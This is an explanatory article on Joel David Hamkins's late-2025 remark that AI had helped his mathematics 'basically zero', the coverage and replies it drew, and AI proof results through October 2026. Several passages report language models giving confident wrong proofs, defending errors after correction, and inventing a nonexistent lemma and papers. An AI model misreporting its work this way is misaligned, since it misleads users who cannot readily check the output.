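# Joel David Hamkins's criticism of AI in mathematics and the response to it

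## What Hamkins said, how it was reported and how readers replied

Joel David Hamkins is an American logician and philosopher at the University of Notre Dame. His main field is set theory, which studies sets and infinite sizes and serves as a foundation for the rest of mathematics. He is also the highest-rated user of MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer one another's questions. At the end of 2025 Hamkins talked for almost four hours with Lex Fridman, a programmer who hosts an interview podcast. They spent about nine and a half minutes discussing whether artificial intelligence helps him do mathematics. Hamkins said it had so far helped "basically zero". News sites and forums repeated the phrase, and their readers argued about whether he was right.

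He was talking about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which learn to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Later, the developer rewards answers that people or automatic checks judge to be good. The prediction stage alone gives a model no way to distinguish a valid proof from a convincing imitation.

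A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, where each symbol has one exact meaning. Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians most often use to check AI-written work. A person or an AI system first has to rewrite the statement and its proof in Lean's language, which is called formalization, and the software then accepts or rejects the proof. Researchers and amateurs have spent years translating basic mathematics into Lean, as Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) described.

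In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Terence Tao*) that formalizing a proof takes about ten times as long as writing it by hand. Formalizing lets mathematicians trust results without checking them themselves. Tao and about 50 collaborators, some of them strangers to one another, were then finishing a project that split a question in algebra into 22 million small ones. They used Lean to check the answers because there were too many for people to check.

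### The exchange on the podcast

Episode 488 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Infinity, Paradoxes that Broke Mathematics, Gödel Incompleteness & the Multiverse*, came out on 31 December 2025. A second listing is dated 1 January 2026, probably because of time zones. AI was a side topic, and none of the nineteen chapters listed on the episode's page is about it. In the *Transcript for Infinity, Paradoxes, Gödel Incompleteness & the Mathematical Multiverse*, the exchange about AI runs from 3:35:28 to 3:44:57, at the end of a chapter on infinite chess.

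Hamkins had been describing his work with Corey Evans, a chess master, on positions for a chessboard without edges. Hamkins would build a position to prove a point about infinity, and Evans would find the loose pawn or escaping bishop that ruined the argument. They repeated this many times until the argument held. Fridman then asked whether AI might be a collaborator too.

Hamkins answered from experience. He had tried various systems, including paid ones, and they typically gave him "garbage answers that are not mathematically correct". He was more frustrated when he pointed out the exact error and the system insisted that nothing was wrong. He said he would refuse to speak again to a person who behaved like that. This behaviour is close to the reverse of what he had just praised in Evans. But Hamkins named no model, gave no dates and described no particular question, so this part of his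 criticism is testimony that others can't check by rerunning his questions or refute with their own good experiences.

Hamkins also said that an LLM tries to give him something that "sounds like a proof", whether or not it is one. Fluent prose can make a reader less alert to errors, a danger he illustrated with his own homework. As an undergraduate at Caltech, he learned LaTeX, the typesetting program now standard in mathematics, when it was still new. His solutions looked like pages from a textbook but got terrible grades. Until then he had seen such typesetting only in published books, where the mathematics is almost always right, and the look of his own pages lulled him into "bonehead mistakes" that he failed to notice.

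Tao had told Fridman much the same thing six months earlier. He said that a bad proof by a person is usually easy to recognize quickly, whereas AI-generated proofs "can look superficially flawless", with errors that are hard to spot and stupid once spotted. The problem is worse in long proofs. Tao gave the example of a 20-step proof with a 10% chance of an error at each step. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole proof is correct is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

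But Hamkins's account of what the systems are "designed" to do is too sweeping, as Tao's explanation shows. A developer can automatically reward a model for a correct numerical answer or a correct proof in Lean. A proof in ordinary prose needs a human reader, and no company can hire enough readers to grade billions of training attempts. So Hamkins's description fits the prose proofs he was asking for much better than it fits answers to contest problems.

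Hamkins also had doubts about other people's success stories. He guessed that they might involve so much back-and-forth that "the mathematical ideas are really coming from the person". Tao had described a case that fits this guess. He tried to steer an AI system through a problem whose solution he already knew, and it kept returning to the method it had started with. He eventually got the proof he wanted, but the effort was "more exhausting than doing it unassisted". One case doesn't establish what happened in the others, but people can check those by reading the saved conversations to see who first wrote down the decisive idea.

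Hamkins's last doubt was philosophical. He wondered whether text generation could ever yield genuine mathematical insight, because the methods seemed to him to rest on "the way words appear on a page" and not on a grasp of the concepts. This doubt is independent of his other criticisms, because a system with no understanding might still produce correct proofs, and people who understand a subject well often make mistakes in it. Hamkins did not say what would count as understanding, and until somebody does, solved problems cannot show whether these systems have it.

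### What he conceded

Hamkins hedged his criticism a good deal. He began by separating "what we have currently" from what might come in future years, so his verdict covers only the systems of late 2025. He said he knew of several prominent mathematicians, whom he respected enormously, who found the tools helpful, which surprised him given his own experience. He then said that maybe his process was no good, he was not interacting with the systems in the right way, or he needed to improve his skill.

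Hamkins was warning ordinary people who ask a chat program for a proof. He excluded work that ties an LLM to Lean, which he called a "totally different" way of operating. He also called AI "amazingly powerful and helpful" for programming and for making images.

Fridman mildly disagreed. He said that getting good results is a skill, and that the user has to provide as much background as possible and be patient with the stupid answers, because a useful connection may turn up among them. Hamkins said this was probably true and added that his own MathOverflow answers must be somewhere in the training data. Fridman said that Hamkins was then essentially talking to himself, and Hamkins replied, "Yeah, maybe."

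### From the podcast to the headlines

The website OfficeChai turned the passage into a news story. Its web address gives the gist of the headline, that LLMs are currently not helpful at all for math research and give garbage answers. This wording keeps "currently" but drops "to me", though the article itself quotes Hamkins as saying "It's not helpful to me." As the story spread to general readers through The Economic Times and The Times of India, and to the forum SoylentNews, "not helpful to me" became "useless for solving math".

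Hamkins reported that a tool had failed him, and a colleague's success with the same tool doesn't contradict that. The claim that AI is useless for mathematics was more quotable, but a single good result would refute it. This stronger claim also left no room for the concessions about colleagues, skill, programming and Lean.

Some coverage gave the opposite impression. Blockchain.News' *AI in Mathematical Logic* presented the conversation as a source of insights into how infinity and set theory could shape future AI, and drew parallels between Hamkins's ideas about a mathematical multiverse and the way AI handles uncertainty. It gave little indication that Hamkins had called the AI's answers garbage.

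### The replies on Hacker News

In early January 2026 the user ablaba posted the OfficeChai story to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *LLMs Are Currently Not Helpful at All for Math Research*. The commenters are anonymous, and there is no reason to suppose they are mathematicians. They made five main arguments, three of which Hamkins had already raised against himself on the podcast.

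Commenters most often replied by citing Tao. Several noted that he speaks well of the tools, and one wrote that he would trust Tao over Hamkins, linking to Tao's account of a recently solved problem. A sceptic answered, wrongly, that Tao had only found it interesting that AI helped other people. In June 2025 Tao described using it himself. He said that an autocomplete tool had once correctly supplied the second case of a proof, which saved him five or ten minutes of typing, and that AI made writing code much less of a chore. These uses are modest, and Hamkins is also enthusiastic about AI for programming. Tao was scathing about literature searches. He estimated that of six papers a model might suggest, maybe one would be real and relevant, one real but irrelevant, and four invented. Although commenters cited Tao against Hamkins, the two men largely agreed about the reliability of AI proofs.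 They disagreed about whether the tools were worth the trouble anyway.

One commenter reasonably suggested that both could be right because they work in different fields, Tao mainly in number theory and Hamkins in logic and foundations. Asaf Karagila, another set theorist, described a relevant test in *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*, listed under 12 January 2026 in his *Blog posts from 2026*. He gave the free version of GPT-5.2, then a recent model, a journal-accepted paper he had written with Moti Gitik and Yair Hayut. He then asked where the mistake was in one of the paper's proofs, although there was no mistake in it.

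ChatGPT claimed to find an error anyway. The paper is about what follows if the smallest inaccessible cardinal is also the smallest measurable cardinal. Both are kinds of very large infinite number. Under the usual axioms of set theory the two are never the same, because every measurable cardinal has inaccessible ones below it. They can be the same only without the axiom of choice, which is one of those axioms. ChatGPT described the proof as making the two equal inside a structure where all the usual axioms hold, which is impossible and is not claimed in the paper. When Karagila objected, ChatGPT conceded the point but placed the supposed error in another step. He cited definitions and theorems against this second claim, but ChatGPT kept defending it until he reached the limit on free use.

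This is very close to what Hamkins complained of. But Karagila had asked a trick question, telling the model that an error existed. On another day he asked for an analysis without that hint, and the model answered that the proof seemed to hold up, an answer he called "okayish". Google's Gemini judged the proof probably correct in one mode. In another it reported a mistake in a Lemma 3.2 that does not exist, then claimed that the authors must have removed the lemma in revision. These tests show that the models had trouble with set theory, but not that they did worse there than in number theory, because Karagila tested only set theory. A shortage of training text is not an obvious explanation for the trouble either, if Hamkins is right that the models were trained on MathOverflow. In October 2026, however, OpenAI announced a result in set theory.

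Others in the thread blamed the user. One wrote that senior people who dismiss AI have often tried it once, years ago, in the most naive way, and another called it a "skill issue". The suggestion that Hamkins had used old or free software is hard to reconcile with his statement that he had used several paid systems. Karagila's experience also shows that the fault was not limited to models from years before. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, made a similar point about mathematicians in general, saying that colleagues who know only earlier models do not yet fully appreciate how useful the tools have become.

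The charge of poor technique has more behind it. Karagila got a much better answer by changing the question. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described a still clearer case in *The QMA Singularity*. He and a co-author needed to control how close the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix could come to 1 as a parameter θ varied. (Eigenvalues are numbers that measure how much a matrix stretches space in particular directions.) Aaronson asked GPT-5, and after five minutes it returned something confident, plausible and wrong. He explained why it was wrong. The next attempt was better, and after half an hour of this the model proposed looking at the function

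Σᵢ 1 / (1 − λᵢ(θ)),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. If any eigenvalue comes close to 1, its term becomes huge, so one well-behaved function keeps watch over all of them at once. Aaronson thought that he and his co-author could have solved the problem themselves in a week or two.

Aaronson's session began as Hamkins's did, with a wrong answer and a correction, but this time the correction worked. The model also supplied the key function, which counts against the suspicion that the ideas in such stories always come from the human. Still, Aaronson could tell at once that the first answer was wrong. A less expert user might have accepted it, which was Hamkins's worry about ordinary users.

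Other commenters proposed connecting the LLM to a proof assistant and not letting it stop until the software accepts the proof. Hamkins had exempted this arrangement from his criticism, so the proposal is not an objection to his view. Mathematicians who work with AI have made similar recommendations. One interviewee in Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* argued that if a chat program produces a proof beyond human understanding, mathematicians should throw it in the garbage and ask for a formalized one. In OpenAI's *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (March 2026), Tao recommended Lean to catch weak steps hidden in polished arguments.

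Another commenter immediately pointed out a gap in this fix. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. For example, Lean's convention for subtracting natural numbers makes 3 − 5 equal 0, so a careless translation can turn a hard question into a trivial one, and Lean will accept the trivial proof. The gap is smaller than it may sound, though, because reading one statement is much less work than reading a whole proof.

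The remaining argument was about money. One commenter quoted the old line that a man will not understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Another wondered whether cuts in federal funding had influenced Tao's recent comments. Neither offered evidence, and a mathematician's motives have no bearing on whether a proof is correct. It is fair to ask about motives when someone makes sweeping claims of usefulness, which are harder to check. Even then, views and financial interests don't match neatly. Perplexity, which sells an AI answer engine, sponsored the episode in which Hamkins called AI answers garbage, and OpenAI published Tao's view that current models are useful assistants but not peers.

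Nobody in the thread wrote as a mathematician under their own name, and no named mathematician appears to have answered Hamkins directly elsewhere. Karagila's post came out twelve days after the episode and does not mention Hamkins. Scientific American was covering AI's progress on the problems Paul Erdős left behind, a story that had started the previous October, before the podcast. Mathematicians were already arguing about these tools when Hamkins spoke, and there is no sign that his remarks started the debate or changed its direction.

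## The evidence available in January 2026: the Olympiad, Erdős problems and Terence Tao

The best-known success of AI in mathematics was five months old when Hamkins's episode came out. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six proof problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an LLM had solved five of the six. Both models scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

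### Gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

OpenAI entered an experimental general-purpose model, which wrote its proofs in ordinary prose under the contest's time limits. Former IMO medallists, not the IMO itself, graded them, according to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that IMO coordinators marked the answers from Google's Gemini by the criteria they use for students. Gemini also worked in prose and kept to the 4.5-hour limit. A year earlier, Google's systems had scored 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days.

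Gemini had the same amount of time as the human contestants but worked under different conditions. Google gave it a collection of high-quality solutions and general hints on IMO problems, and it explored several lines of attack at once before answering. The IMO confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl explained that AI developers commonly have a model generate many solutions and submit the one it rates highest. She compared this to letting several students work separately and hand in only the best script. If a system has a 30% chance of solving a problem on one attempt, ten independent attempts have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including a correct solution, though the system still has to recognize it. Tao warned on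 the social network Mastodon that what AI can do depends on how one tests it.

Neither model was on sale in July 2025. Riehl cited a parallel test of publicly available models, in which none of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and two OpenAI models produced a completely correct solution. So a mathematician who paid for a chat program that summer could easily have got garbage from it while the same company's unreleased model was winning a medal.

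The Olympiad result is still evidence that an LLM can write a correct proof in prose, because experienced markers gave these proofs full marks. It is much weaker evidence about research. An IMO problem is guaranteed to have a short solution that needs only school mathematics, whereas a researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true, or whether it is the right one to try to prove. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". In Riehl's own trials, LLMs did well on standard topics but made subtle mistakes at the frontier. Every model Riehl asked wrongly treated idempotents (operations that change nothing more when repeated) as behaving the same way in weak infinite-dimensional categories as in ordinary ones.

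### Erdős problems: papers found, methods adapted, problems solved

The problems Paul Erdős left behind are closer to research. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, has catalogued more than 1,000 of them at erdosproblems.com since 2023, ranging from minor to famous. The site uses "open" in a weak sense. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that it means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

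Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem #339 looked too easy to be open, so he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom objected that it had found existing papers he didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post. The papers were still a real find. In June Tao had guessed that about one in six papers suggested by a model would be real and relevant, and by October a model was finding papers that Bloom had missed.

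The next big announcement failed for the same reason. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price spent December giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how they learned to make a problem sound easier than it was, because the model made little progress when told that the answer was unknown. Price also had a fresh chat session check each solution, which avoids the kind of exchange that annoyed Hamkins, in which a model keeps defending its answer. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto announced that an LLM had solved problem #333 by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

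When the podcast came out on 31 December, mathematicians did not yet regard any Erdős problem as fully solved by AI alone. That changed six days later with problem #728, which asks how large the gap k = a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! k!. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the AI's proof that k can be about as large as log n infinitely often, even with a and b well below n.

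The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, and must then show that the binomial coefficient "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m". By an old theorem of Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides "2m choose m" equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 5, the binary sum 101 + 101 has two carries, and "10 choose 5" is 252, or 2² × 63. So the proof needs an m that produces many carries in every relevant base, while none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. The proof shows by counting that most numbers between M and 2M qualify once M is large.

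Barreto posted a first version of the solution on 4 January. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument, and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, had turned it into a Lean proof. But Erdős's wording was vague, and other users of the site decided that this solved only part of the problem. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could also handle the interpretation they had now agreed on. The reply was yes, and Aristotle finished the Lean proof on 6 January. People had settled how to interpret the problem, but Barreto confirmed that he had not passed on anyone's mathematical observations, and Tao vouched for the solution as autonomous. A literature search found no earlier solution.

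This is a counterexample to Hamkins's guess that the ideas in such stories really come from the person, because nobody steered the model to its method. But it does not show that the ideas were new, since the method was already in print. Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem in much the same way on closely related questions. When users of the site asked him about #728, he replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his old argument, using a lemma identical to one in the AI's proof. AI systems solved #729 and #401 within the following week, and variations on the same argument turned out to work for both.

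Neel Somani, a software engineer, had the success that reached the most general readers. He pasted a problem into ChatGPT, got a full solution after 15 minutes and formalized it with Harmonic's software. The TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* added that the model had come across a 2013 MathOverflow post in which Noam Elkies of Harvard solved a similar problem, though its own proof differed from his in important ways. These details match problem #397. Write B(m) for "2m choose m". The problem asks whether products of different B's are equal in only finitely many cases. They are equal in infinitely many, because for every a ≥ 2

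B(a) · B(2a + 2) · B(c) = B(a + 1) · B(2a) · B(c + 1), where c = 8a² + 8a + 1.

Anyone can verify this by cancelling factorials. Problem #397 later turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO, as Feng and colleagues noted. Their system had found the same counterexample in December. They concluded that some open Erdős problems can be almost trivial to solve.

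Feng and colleagues, most of them at or working with Google DeepMind, also supplied the best figures on reliability. From 2 to 9 December 2025 they ran Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then listed as open. Aletheia includes a checker that reads proofs in ordinary language, and it passed 212 answers as potentially correct. People could give a definite verdict on 200 of them:

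| Verdict on the answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that the system had checked and approved were wrong. This strongly supports Hamkins's complaint about reliability, and the evidence comes from a company that sells the technology. Of the 13 good answers, five pointed to solutions already in print and three were rediscoveries. The other five seemed to be new, but three settled only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the five would make a research paper. The best was the solution to problem #1051, which did not seem to them to follow any earlier human argument directly.

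The researchers spent the most time checking whether a correct solution was already known and whether it answered the intended question, two checks that Lean can't help with. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without identifying its source. They searched Aletheia's logs for copying in the three rediscoveries and found none, but the logs can't show what the model learned in training.

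### Who solved problem #1026

The commenter who trusted Tao over Hamkins linked to Tao's blog post of 8 December 2025 about Erdős problem #1026. In this problem, one chooses some numbers from a sequence of distinct positive numbers, keeping their order, so that the chosen numbers only rise or only fall. The goal is to find the largest share of the total that one can always get. With three numbers, the share is two thirds, because any two of them either rise or fall, so one can leave out the smallest. With k² numbers, it is 1/k.

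Erdős's 1975 wording was unclear, and people on Bloom's site turned it into this question. The mathematician Boris Alexeev then gave the case of k² numbers to Aristotle, which found a proof in Lean by itself. For rows of other lengths, Tao used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for good examples by repeatedly rewriting programs. He guessed a general formula from the fractions it returned. Another participant, Lawrence Wu, connected the question to the packing of squares into a larger square, and existing human theorems about packing completed the proof of Tao's formula.

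The packing argument for k² numbers represents each number x by a square of side x. The square's right edge is at the largest total of any rising selection that ends with x, and its top edge is at the largest total of any falling selection that ends with x. No two squares overlap, because the later of two numbers always extends either a rising or a falling selection that ends with the earlier one. If S is the largest total of any rising or falling selection, all the squares fit inside a square of side S, so the sum of the x² is at most S². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the total of all the numbers is at most k² times the sum of the x². Hence S is at least that total divided by k.

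Hamkins's suspicion is about half right for problem #1026. People worked out what to ask, guessed the general formula and saw the link to packing. But no person gave Aristotle the idea for its proof, and AlphaEvolve's examples made the formula much easier to guess. The case is also weaker evidence of discovery than it first appeared, because Feng and colleagues list #1026 among the problems whose AI-assisted solutions turned out to be redundant with earlier literature.

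### Tao's position at the turn of the year

By then Tao was using AI for more than the typing and coding he had described in June. Problem #367 is a typical example. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and does mathematics in his spare time, proposed a disproof that depended on an identity. Tao gave the identity to Gemini Deep Think to verify, and Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize the proof in Lean. Tao wrote that AI assistance was "now becoming routine" on the Erdős site, in a post that dwohnitmok summarized in *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

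In January Tao wrote on Mastodon that AI had solved #728 "more or less autonomously", calling this evidence of a "genuine increase in capability". But he added that the solution used existing methods, and that in most earlier cases somebody had later found the answer in the literature. His explanation for why nobody had solved #728 before was that Erdős had misstated the problem, and people had reconstructed the intended version only a few months earlier. On the wiki where he tracks AI's contributions, Tao at that point credited AI with meaningful autonomous progress on eight problems and with finding or extending earlier research on six more. He thought AI suited the long tail of obscure and often straightforward Erdős problems because it can work through so many of them.

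Tao's June warning about flawless-looking proofs still stood, and it is nearly the same as Hamkins's complaint. Feng and colleagues followed Tao's advice to report their failure figures prominently. Tao and Hamkins also both trusted Lean far more than prose. They differed mainly in what they wanted from the tools. Hamkins wanted a conversation partner, like the chess master who found the holes in his positions. Tao gave the software small jobs in Erdős problems #367 and #1026, and he had other people and a proof assistant to help check the results. Someone who works alone on questions that are hard to put into Lean would get less out of the same tools.

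### Reports from two other users

Aaron Pixton, an algebraic geometer at the University of Michigan, had been experimenting with LLMs for three years when he wrote up his experience in *Large Language Models in Math* in August 2025. Pixton (2025) found them helpful for writing code to test examples, finding papers and LaTeX, but unhelpful for coming up with proofs, reading papers and learning mathematics. In his view, they are useful where the output is easy to check. One can run a program on a small case already worked out by hand, but checking a proof is hard work.

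Pixton thought LLM proofs were especially hard to check because any line may be wrong, whereas a human proof usually has a few places where an error is likely, and a reader knows to look there. He had seen an LLM proof that treated odd and even n separately and, in the even case, assumed that n/2 was odd, which is false for every multiple of 4. He also thought that the models used only standard techniques, so even a correct proof was unlikely to be interesting. But he had more success searching the literature with an LLM than Tao had had two months earlier. He suspected that every connected graph should have a natural vector space whose dimension is the number of the graph's spanning trees, which would be hard to look up by keyword. An LLM suggested a few papers, including exactly what he wanted.

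The philosopher Alexander Pruss tested LLMs on set theory, Hamkins's own field. In December 2025 he wanted to know whether one can prove a stronger version of Cantor's theorem (that a set always has more subsets than elements) without the axiom of choice. Pruss (2025) reported in *Using general purpose LLMs to help with set theory questions* that Gemini attempted a proof by contradiction, failed to reach a contradiction and presented the proof as complete anyway. Its explanation of one step used the axiom he had ruled out, without mentioning it. When he objected, Gemini's reply acknowledged this but defended that form of the axiom as weak and widely accepted. ChatGPT's attempt was wrong in a different way. Pruss got a correct answer on MathOverflow.

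He then asked whether there is a limit to the number of points in a compact Hausdorff space with the "countable chain condition", which rules out uncountably many non-overlapping open regions. There is no limit, because a product of any number of two-point spaces qualifies. Gemini answered that there was one and cited a "deep" 1974 theorem, supposedly implying that every such space is separable, meaning that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to all the others. When Pruss asked ChatGPT whether this was true, it answered that the usual axioms of set theory could not settle the claim, but they prove it false. ChatGPT answered the original question correctly, but its argument relied on an inequality pointing the wrong way.

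Gemini's false claim still helped Pruss, because it led him to see that the size of such spaces was connected with separability, and a MathOverflow answer about separability then led him to the solution. He concluded that a person who knows the subject can extract something useful, but that "you can't trust anything set theoretic the LLM gives", even with a source attached. He had used the default settings, and he later commented that Gemini 3 Pro got the question about the spaces right.

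## What AI systems proved during 2026, including a result in set theory

The Erdős problems were a flawed test of AI because a forgotten paper might already contain the answer, and because few mathematicians needed the answers for their own work. In February 2026 eleven leading mathematicians launched First Proof, a test meant to avoid both flaws. They chose ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not yet published. Each was a lemma, a minor theorem used to prove a larger one, of the kind a professor might give a talented graduate student.

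### Three rounds of First Proof

The organisers posted the problems on 5 February and their solutions on 14 February. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that in the organisers' own trials, LLMs wrote a confident proof for every problem, but only two of the ten were correct. One of those two was nearly identical to a proof that already existed. For another problem, an archived copy of an organiser's website contained a sketch of the proof, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

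Amateurs and companies circulated many more attempts. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, glanced over some of them during the week. He told Scientific American that the models' occasional success on a problem was very impressive, "but they're generating a huge amount of garbage". Hamkins makes the same complaint and also uses the word "garbage". Litt was judging output that many different users had obtained from the models.

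OpenAI's own entry did better. OpenAI thought at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. But its unreleased model had worked with feedback from expert mathematicians, although First Proof's rules forbade mathematical help from people. Nobody outside the company could tell which ideas came from the model and which from the mathematicians, so Hamkins's suspicion about success stories was fair here.

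The second round, in June, was limited to publicly available models, and paid experts graded the answers. According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) published the answers and the referees' reports in *First Proof Second Batch*. A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions. Some answers were borderline, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's score as six or seven out of ten.

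That system, ProofCouncil, ran ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and let it consult models from Anthropic and Google when it got stuck. On its own, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. *ProofCouncil* (2026) put the system's cost at about $350 a problem, compared with $12 for a single query to ChatGPT. In one case an AI system carried out a strategy that the people who posed the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

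In the third round, held in October, each system had 24 hours, one attempt at each problem and no human input. Wrong answers now lost points, which gave developers a reason to have their systems submit nothing when an answer was uncertain. About 30 referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). The scores below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

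| System | Main underlying models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | (the model by itself) | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (submitted only 5) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for all ten problems. Every problem got a correct answer from at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October scores, because both the problems and the marking changed. Even so, a mathematician who repeated Hamkins's experiment in October would have had a much better tool than the systems that got two out of ten right in February.

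Users would still have had to check the tool's answers. Three of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers failed, and an ordinary user has no referees to identify them. Siege withheld half of its answers, and two of the five it submitted were not correct. The referees also found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's answers, and they disliked the writing even in many of ProofCouncil's.

### The unit distance counterexample

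People had already solved First Proof's problems. On 20 May, between the first two rounds, OpenAI announced a result that nobody had been able to prove and most experts had thought false.

Given n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2n pairs. In 1946 Erdős did better by choosing the spacing carefully. Among points with whole-number coordinates, the distance √65 occurs in many directions, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Each point well inside the grid has 16 others at that distance, compared with four at distance 1. Shrinking a large grid so that √65 becomes the unit therefore gives about 8n pairs.

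Other distances occur in more directions still, and by using them in ever larger grids Erdős got

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a positive constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the best possible, so that for any fixed ε > 0 the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The counterexample gives more than n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ and arbitrarily large n. Live in the Future gives the figure 0.014 for δ. This is a tiny gain for any number of points that one could draw, but it does not die away.

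The new idea came from algebraic number theory, which studies factoring in number systems larger than the whole numbers. The grid point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + bi, where i² = −1. In this system 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives 4 + 7i or 8 − i, which correspond to the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. The counterexample replaces this system with much larger ones, where factoring produces far more pairs at the same distance. Quanta Magazine reported that nobody had successfully applied such ideas to the problem before.

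OpenAI's researchers gave the conjecture to an internal LLM trained for general reasoning and asked whether Erdős was right. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning and calculation, ending in the counterexample. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes an OpenAI statement describing the attempt as part of an evaluation on a collection of Erdős problems. People checked the proof, simplified it and, within weeks, substantially improved the bound.

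The account of the session comes from OpenAI, but the mathematics supports it. Most experts believed the conjecture, so someone guiding the model by expert opinion would have steered it towards a proof rather than a counterexample. Hamkins's guess about where the ideas come from is wrong in this case, which involves a much more important problem than #728. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

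Kevin Buzzard's first question was whether the proof was in Lean. It was not, but less than a week later the company Logical Intelligence sent him a partial formalization, which proved that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of number theory. Nobody had formalized that theorem, whose proof takes more than 100 pages. On 26 June Boris Alexeev, now at OpenAI, announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete formalization that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. The model wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Buzzard pointed out in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that Lean's main library has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write.

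Until then, one could reasonably reply to Hamkins's critics that Lean could check AI proofs only in areas that people had already spent years formalizing. In 2025, Buzzard himself had considered the number theory in question out of reach.

### Results from August to October

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed on 1 August with ten more results, including the first construction of a non-sofic group, a kind of group that no one had known to exist. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see another of the ten problems, on Ramsey numbers, solved in his lifetime. In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the company had released the paper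 with a Lean version. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists this theorem among those that people or machines have fully formalized.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers at once. The result closest to Hamkins's own work was "The Partition Principle does not imply Choice", which Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists as number 244, among the results in logic. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers contained full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted. That is a success rate of about 9%, on problems far harder than a typical user's. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

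### The Partition Principle and the Axiom of Choice

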